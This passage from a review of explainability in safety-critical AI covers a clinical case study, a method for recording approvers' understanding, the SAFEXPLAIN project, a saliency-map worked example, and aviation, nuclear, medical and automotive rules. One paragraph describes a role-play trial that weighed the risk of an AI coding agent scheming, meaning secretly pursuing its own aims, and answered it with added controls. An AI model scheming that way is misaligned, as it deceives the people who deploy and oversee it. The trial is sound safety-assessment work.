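Jia and colleagues acknowledge that evidence from one patient cannot establish robustness and that nobody has used the model in a hospital. They left the claims about data quality and correct software for others to develop, and they say that their evidence does not justify deployment, which would often require clinical trials. They conclude that explanation methods are valuable for safety but not sufficient. Their case supports the claim of insufficiency better than the claim of value, because simpler experiments could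 have settled the questions about training data and robustness more directly. The ranking of inputs was the most useful of the three explanations, since it gave clinicians something to object to.

### Recording what the decision-maker understands

An assessor can have excellent explanations and still not understand the safety case. This danger has grown because AI can now write a safety case that reads well even if nobody involved understands it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever approves a system should document their own understanding as part of the decision.

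Their method produces two main documents. The first, the Understanding Basis, extends the safety case. It has to show that the argument is consistent, rests on evidence, agrees with outside knowledge or explains any differences, and uses simplifications that are true enough for the decision. A short decision tree that imitates a network is one such simplification, so the developers would have to justify its errors.

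In the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand four things well enough: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. She must be able to reason about each one, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. Where she relies on someone else's understanding, she says so and explains why she trusts that person.

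She also lists what she does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. For a pedestrian detector, the list might include these invented entries:

| Item | Does she understand it? | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the network's layers recognise a leg | No | No, because the case relies on measured miss rates and a radar backup | Records the gap |
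| Why the team used artificial fog in its tests | Partly | Yes, because the car will drive in real fog | Finds out, relies on a named expert with reasons, or withholds approval |

An assessor using this method could approve a neural network without knowing how it works, as long as she can explain why her decision does not depend on that knowledge. She could also reject a fully readable model because she does not understand how its developers chose the test data.

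Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks in a role-play about a fictional robotics company. Its chief executive wanted to use an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. A team of four played the experts and decision-makers. They focused especially on the risk of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims.

The team first planned to deploy the agent throughout the company but found objections it could not answer. The team then limited the agent to product development and added controls. In the end, it changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the case.

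This is encouraging, but the trial had no comparison group, and a thorough review of an ordinary safety case might have led to the same changes. The team also devised tests for the decision-maker, but nobody took them. One would check whether she can find the logical flaw in a plausible AI-written argument. Such a test would provide some of the missing evidence on how well assessors catch errors.

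### What SAFEXPLAIN built

SAFEXPLAIN, a European project that ran from 2022 to 2025, produced working demonstrations. Six organisations led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center aimed to make AI fit for certification in cars, trains and spacecraft. SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex to conventional safety management that adds steps for systems that contain AI.

CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI*, the project's official report up to March 2024, describes system designs for three roles of AI: only supplying extra information, intervening in how the system manages safety, or performing the safety function itself. The project also developed checks on whether to trust a prediction. They test whether the input differs from the training data, as when a dog appears before a network trained only on people, whether the network is reliable even for familiar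 inputs, and whether the input contains enough information, which it may not if objects overlap.

Despite the project's name, these checks are closer to the monitors described earlier than to explanations of a network's reasoning. The software library that SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released in October consists largely of tools for estimating uncertainty, detecting anomalies and combining several models. It also includes a simpler stand-in for deep object detectors.

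The car demonstration runs in a simulator. In SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025), one component detects lanes and objects, a second uses rules to decide when to brake, and a third monitors the quality of the detections. An engineer can read the rules and see why the car braked for a reported pedestrian. As with the retinal system, this does not explain why the first component reported or missed a pedestrian.

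The space demonstration simulated a spacecraft approaching a satellite. AIKO, the company that led this part, reports in *SAFEXPLAIN* that the team added sensor noise, delayed some images and tampered with the model, and that the system detected every fault. AIKO does not say how many faults or false alarms there were. If there were 20 faults, detecting them all would only support a detection rate above about 86%, and real faults may be harder to detect than planted ones. AIKO's conclusion that explainable autonomy in space is ready to deploy goes well beyond this evidence.

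CORDIS reports that relevant outside bodies assessed the development process positively. *Alignment and complementarity between AI-FSM and ASPICE MLE* (2025) found that the process used in the railway demonstration was largely compatible with a standard model for assessing car software development, though with some limitations. Both assessments concern how a team should work and do not amount to approval of a particular train, car or spacecraft.

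*SafeX*, a framework for self-driving cars, is at an earlier stage, as it is a design for others to build. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes using it to combine explanation methods with monitors, one of which would check an object detector's pedestrian detections.

### One saliency map for a pedestrian detector

An assessor who receives an explanation as evidence can ask four questions about it:

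1. Which claim in the safety case does it support?
2. How did the developers measure its fidelity?
3. On which inputs does it fail?
4. Would the safety case stand without it?

Suppose a manufacturer submits one saliency map for a car's pedestrian detector. The map highlights the head and legs of a woman photographed on a zebra crossing. According to the caption, the detector recognises people rather than crossings.

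The caption makes a claim about every pedestrian, but the map covers only one. If the detector relied on the crossing in a tenth of all photographs, a randomly chosen map would still look fine nine times out of ten. The chance that maps for 30 random photographs would all look fine is only 4%, provided that the method reveals the problem whenever it occurs. If the manufacturer picked the photograph because its map looked good, the assessor can learn almost nothing from the map. Even in this photograph, the highlighted legs might matter because of their shape or because the woman is wearing dark trousers. Jia and colleagues point out that highlighted regions may not match concepts that people use, and suggest measuring the influence of a chosen concept instead. Here, that concept could be "crossing".

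To measure fidelity, the developers could first replace the network's weights with random numbers and check that the map changes. Some methods of making maps fail this test. The developers could then cover parts of the photograph. Suppose the detector's score falls from 0.92 to 0.35 when they cover the head and legs, but only to 0.88 when they cover an equal area of the crossing. The map is then roughly correct for this detection. The developers would have to repeat the test on many photographs, and make new maps whenever they retrain the network.

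The assessor should be most concerned about pedestrians whom the detector misses. The detector reports nothing for them, so methods that explain its detections, such as maps, leave them out. The developers could instead examine the scores that fell just below the detection threshold, especially for the kinds of pedestrian the detector often misses. In SMIRK's tests, these were children and, after the team added the anomaly detector, a construction worker.

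The easiest way to answer the last question is to remove the map from the safety case. Suppose the developers tested the detector on 3,000 pedestrians on crossings and it missed 30. When they edited the crossings out of the same photographs, it missed 33. This result directly supports the claim that the detector hardly depends on crossings, so the safety case doesn't need the map. The developers could still mention the map in the development log if it gave them the idea for the test. If the detector had missed 120 after they removed the crossings, the claim would be false however sensible the map looked. If they never ran the test, the claim rests on a single photograph, and the assessor should send it back.

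## What regulators and standards require

An industry's rules partly determine whether an assessor can insist on such a test or on a comparison with an interpretable model. The rules may require developers to prefer an interpretable model, justify their choice of model type, or explain the model's behaviour to certain people.

A law binds everyone it covers. A regulator's guidance describes what its staff expect to see, but developers can often satisfy the regulator in another way. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires it.

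### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a binding law that covers many industries. Its main technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and AI in many medical devices.

Annex IV of the Act requires developers of a high-risk system to document its general logic and their key design choices, including "the rationale and assumptions made". They must also record any trade-offs they made in meeting the Act's technical requirements. Choosing a neural network over an explainable boosting machine for a hospital alarm is a key design choice, so the company should document its reason. But the Act does not define what counts as a good reason or require the company to have tried an interpretable model.

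Article 13 requires developers to make the system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limits and the circumstances in which it may be dangerous. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A hospital might be able to use an alarm appropriately if it knows that the alarm catches 88 of every 100 deteriorating patients and does worse with those over 85. The wording leaves room for dispute about how much more the hospital needs to understand.

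Under the EU AI Act, an explanation cannot make up for poor performance, because Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Article 14 requires that people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits and override it.

The Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, such as a refusal of credit. This right does not cover safety components in critical infrastructure, so it is more relevant to Rudin's examples from courts and lending than to a power station.

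These duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Aircraft and cars come under separate EU safety laws, and most of the AI Act does not apply to them directly. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules for those industries.

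### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published unusually detailed guidance on explaining machine learning, though the guidance is not law. Its *Concept Paper* of March 2024 sets objectives for companies that seek approval for a system.

#### Choosing a model

EASA expects a company to state in its planning documents its requirements for selecting a model and how explainable the selected model is. This makes it harder to invent reasons for the choice afterwards. The company also has to consider bias, the error from a model too simple to capture real patterns, and variance, the error from a model so flexible that it changes a lot when developers train it on a different sample.

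Developers usually select the model with the lowest error on the data they use to compare candidates. EASA says that they "may" instead select a simpler model with more bias if it meets the performance requirements, because simpler models are usually easier to train and explain and may work better on new data. This does not require developers to choose the simpler model.

Another objective seems to favour simple models more strongly. It asks for a guaranteed limit on how much worse a model will perform in use than it did on its training data. A classic formula for this limit is

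gap < √[(*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*].

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails, and *d* measures how flexible the type of model is. Suppose developers have a million examples and set *δ* to 5%. For a simple model with *d* = 10, the error rate in use will be at most 1.1 percentage points higher than in training. For a network with *d* = 100,000, the limit is a useless 55 points. The developers would need almost 10 billion examples to bring it down to 1.1 points.

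EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks, so it allows companies to calculate a limit from a large separate test set instead. That calculation does not depend on the model's complexity. In practice, the objective requires more testing rather than a simpler model.

EASA strictly limits where companies may use machine learning. Aviation engineers give each part of a system an assurance level according to the harm its failure could do, with A for catastrophic failures and B for hazardous ones. For now, EASA will not accept applications in which the machine-learning component includes parts at level A or B. For models trained without labelled examples, it will accept only level D, where a failure would have minor effects. Explaining a network well does not exempt a company from these limits. The limits apply to machine learning in general, so they could also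 exclude a decision tree that learned its rules from data.

#### Explanations for engineers and investigators

EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system and separates the explanations that engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need from those that pilots and other users need.

Companies have to list everyone in the first group who needs explanations and what each needs them for. The explanations should at least clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help detect any remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. The last is the hardest, because an explanation that reveals no fault is only weak evidence that none exists.

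Companies also have to document their explanation methods, though naming a method does not show that its explanations are faithful to the network. EASA gives two examples, saliency maps and simple models that imitate the network around a particular input, but requires neither. The examples come from its joint project with Daedalean, a flight software company. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project used a network that detects nearby aircraft to look for gaps in other assurance work that explanation methods might fill.

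Several objectives under the heading of explainability have little to do with a model's reasoning. Companies have to design the system so that it can:

- indicate how confident it is in each output
- check that its inputs are within the range and distribution for which the company has shown that it works
- check that its outputs and its confidence stay within set limits.

These are monitors, and a complete black box could have all of them.

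The company has to provide a way to record the system's inputs and outputs in order, along with its interactions with the crew. If the system is on board an aircraft, the memory holding this record has to survive a crash. Investigators can use the record to establish what the network did before an accident, but to find out why, they would also have to rerun the same version of the network.

EASA says that explaining a model is "impractical" without first having confidence in its performance. It also accepts that engineers may not always be able to understand a model's inner workings, in which case they may have to control the remaining risk in other ways. Explanation therefore supplements the evidence from data, training and tests but cannot replace it.

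#### Explanations for pilots

The explanations EASA asks for pilots to receive depend on how much the system decides. If the system only helps the crew notice something, such as other aircraft nearby, EASA asks for no new kind of explanation. If it recommends an airport for a diversion, the pilot needs an explanation to decide whether to follow the advice. A system that acts by itself under the pilot's oversight also has to explain its actions. A fully autonomous aircraft has no pilot who would need an explanation.

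The crew therefore needs no explanations when the system has the most authority. Engineers and investigators still need them at every level of authority, and their work is more important when no pilot can correct a fault.

An explanation should help the pilot judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. If an assistant recommends diverting to one airport instead of a nearer one, the pilot can check an explanation such as "Crosswind above the limit at the nearer airport, according to the 14:20 weather report." A list of the network's most influential inputs would be much less useful. EASA also expects companies to adjust the amount of detail to the pilot's expertise and the time available.

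The timing of an explanation also matters. For example, the system should tell the crew before it lowers the landing gear, because the gear affects how the aircraft flies. In urgent situations, EASA sees no need for an immediate explanation, and the system can give one afterwards. Pilots can also learn in training how the system usually behaves, which helps them interpret its actions without a message.

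EASA requires companies to ensure that each explanation is valid but suggests no method. Measuring fidelity would be part of such a method. Jabbour's experiment with doctors suggests that companies should also test whether pilots make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

#### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with draft specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA describes them as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the draft classifies systems by their level of authority and also takes into account their effect on safety.

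The draft provides a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal to connect it to the rules for each part of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference lists the first proposal among its recent work but not the second (EASA, 2026).

The same paper suggests questions that other countries' authorities could ask companies about the system's purpose, its data, validation evidence, the role of people and monitoring after approval. None is about whether a simpler model would have worked. EASA also suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does not suggest the same for a tool that only explains its outputs.

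EASA has also proposed extending its guidance to models that learn by trial and error, systems based on explicit symbols and rules, and more autonomous operations (*EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*, EASA, 2026). The consultation closed on 12 August 2026.

The industry's own standard is also unfinished, so companies can follow only a draft of it. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main document, ARP6983/ED-324, will cover how to develop and assure aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The target is now 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's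 *WG-114*, and a companion document on use cases should follow in June 2027.

### Nuclear power

British law requires nuclear operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and it lets them choose the technology. Inspectors from ONR, the nuclear regulator, judge safety cases against its *Safety Assessment Principles*. The principles are guidance for inspectors rather than law, but an operator that departs from them needs a convincing alternative.

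For safety systems that depend on software, the principles call for a justification with two legs:

1. **Production excellence.** The developers show that they made the system well. They follow accepted standards from the specification onwards, manage quality properly, and test every function.
2. **Independent confidence building.** People independent of the supplier examine the finished software in depth and check the test programme. They may analyse the code with their own tools and run large numbers of random tests.

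Developers can follow a good process and still leave a fault in the product, and an independent examination can miss a fault that a better process would have prevented. Each leg guards against weaknesses in the other. If the first leg has gaps, the operator has to identify and compensate for them.

Suppose a conventional program has to shut down a reactor when the pressure exceeds 160 bar. For the first leg, the developers can trace this requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. For the second, an independent engineer can analyse those lines and confirm that no other part of the program blocks the shutdown.

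The developers of a neural network cannot point to a few weights that implement the requirement, and they may not have a complete requirement to trace. Adelard names the lack of specification and the opacity of the network's decisions as two reasons engineers struggle to analyse its hazards. The first leg then depends largely on how the developers chose the data, trained the network and tested it.

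The independent engineer has the same difficulty, since reading the weights of a large network reveals little. She can test the network, but if she uses the developers' simulator, the two legs are no longer independent. If the simulator leaves out one kind of pipe leak, neither her tests nor theirs will show whether the network responds to it. She would need her own data or her own simulator, and her tests would still have the limits described earlier.

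Explanation methods could strengthen the second leg by helping her search for faults. Formal verification could do more if the network is small and takes only a few temperatures and pressures as inputs. But an interpretable model for the same task would let both teams work much as they do with conventional software. The two-leg approach therefore favours interpretable models in practice, although the principles do not require developers to prefer them.

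A network that keeps learning after installation would be even harder to justify, because the operator would have to show that every change the network might make is safe. Adelard thinks this is likely to be infeasible in most cases, and EASA does not currently accept such systems.

In September 2024, ONR and its Canadian and American counterparts published a joint paper on developing AI for nuclear uses. Adelard describes it as a set of considerations. It is a white paper, so it creates no legal duties and does not replace the two legs.

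### Medical devices

American and British regulators put more weight on a medical device's performance than on its logic. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and Health Canada published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The principles define transparency as clearly communicating information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic.

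Under this definition, a manufacturer could be transparent about a black box by telling doctors which patients it was tested on and where it does badly. In their earlier principles, from 2021, the three regulators call for tests in clinically relevant conditions and ask manufacturers to consider how well doctors and the model perform together, which Jabbour's experiment measured. Neither set of principles is binding.

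In the United States, the binding rules for medical devices come from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which requires evidence that devices are safe and effective but does not require manufacturers to prefer interpretable models. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what to submit for devices that use AI. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model, explain how they developed it, and report its performance for relevant groups of patients.

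Under one part of the Act, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a health professional can fall outside the definition of a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. An explanation can therefore help a product avoid device regulation.

But the software must also meet other conditions, such as not analysing medical images or signals from devices that monitor patients. A network that reads X-rays remains a medical device even if it produces an excellent heatmap, and a hospital monitor that analyses readings from an oxygen sensor probably does too. The exemption also depends only on what doctors are able to review, and Jabbour's experiment showed that they may still miss errors.

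The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are binding in Britain, set general requirements for safety and performance but do not require manufacturers to prefer interpretable models. The MHRA has a strand of work called Project Glass Box on how the interpretability of AI affects the safety and effectiveness of devices.

### Road vehicles and industrial control

The main international document on AI safety in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It supplements existing vehicle safety standards such as ISO 26262. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard, and compliance is voluntary. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, choose and design a model, test it, and assemble an argument that the component is safe enough. They have to defend their design in that argument, but they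 can use a neural network.

The United Nations rules for self-driving vehicles, described at the start, will carry more legal force once the binding version takes effect.

IEC 61508 is the basic standard for industrial control and covers electronic safety systems in general. Its 2010 edition offers little guidance for developers of neural networks. It recommends against using AI to correct faults at the three highest of its four safety integrity levels.

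ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, tries to fill this gap. It sorts AI technology into three classes according to whether engineers can meet existing safety standards:

| Class | Can engineers develop and review it under existing safety standards? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | A small decision tree that engineers convert into ordinary code and inspect |
| II | Not completely, but they can identify other methods that make up for what is missing | A small network with a few sensor inputs, which engineers can verify formally |
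| III | No, and they know of no methods that would make up for it | A large network that controls a dangerous process without any backup |

The examples are not from the technical report. The report also considers how a system uses AI. A network that makes decisions within a safety function needs far more evidence than one that engineers use only during development, or one that other equipment prevents from affecting safety.

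This classification gives developers a practical reason to choose an interpretable model, since engineers may be able to check it with methods they already use. But the classes depend on whether suitable methods exist, not on readability. A proof might move an unreadable network from class III to class II, whereas a heatmap for each decision probably would not. The technical report treats transparency and explainability as one of several risk factors, which also include the degree of automation and the maturity of the technology.

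A technical report of this kind contains information rather than requirements, so nobody can formally comply with it. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

### The regimes compared

None of these regimes has adopted Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well, or her weaker proposal that companies publish the accuracy of interpretable methods. The AI Act's duty to record the reasons for design choices comes closest, but a company can meet it without building an interpretable model. None accepts an explanation alone as proof that a system is safe. The American exemption for some medical software comes closest to doing so, but it also has other conditions.

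| Regime | Status in late 2026 | Must developers prefer an interpretable model? | Must they justify the choice of model? | Must they explain its behaviour, and to whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law, with high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 under the May 2026 agreement | No | Yes, as a key design choice | Deployers must be able to interpret outputs |
| EASA *Concept Paper* | Guidance, with regulations in draft | No, but they may choose a simpler model | Yes, in planning documents | Yes, to engineers, authorities and investigators, and to pilots when they need it |
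| UK nuclear | Binding duty to reduce risk, with guidance on the two legs | No, but the two legs favour one | Yes, as part of the safety case | No separate duty, but inspectors must be able to judge the case |
| US medical devices | Binding law, with guidance on AI | No | The FDA's draft asks for a description of the model | Principles ask for its logic "when available" |
| UK medical devices | Binding law, with joint principles on AI | No | No specific duty | As in the US principles |
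| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | No | Yes, within the safety argument | Only where the safety argument needs it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information only, with a successor in development | No, but one may fit existing standards more easily | No formal duty | No formal duty |
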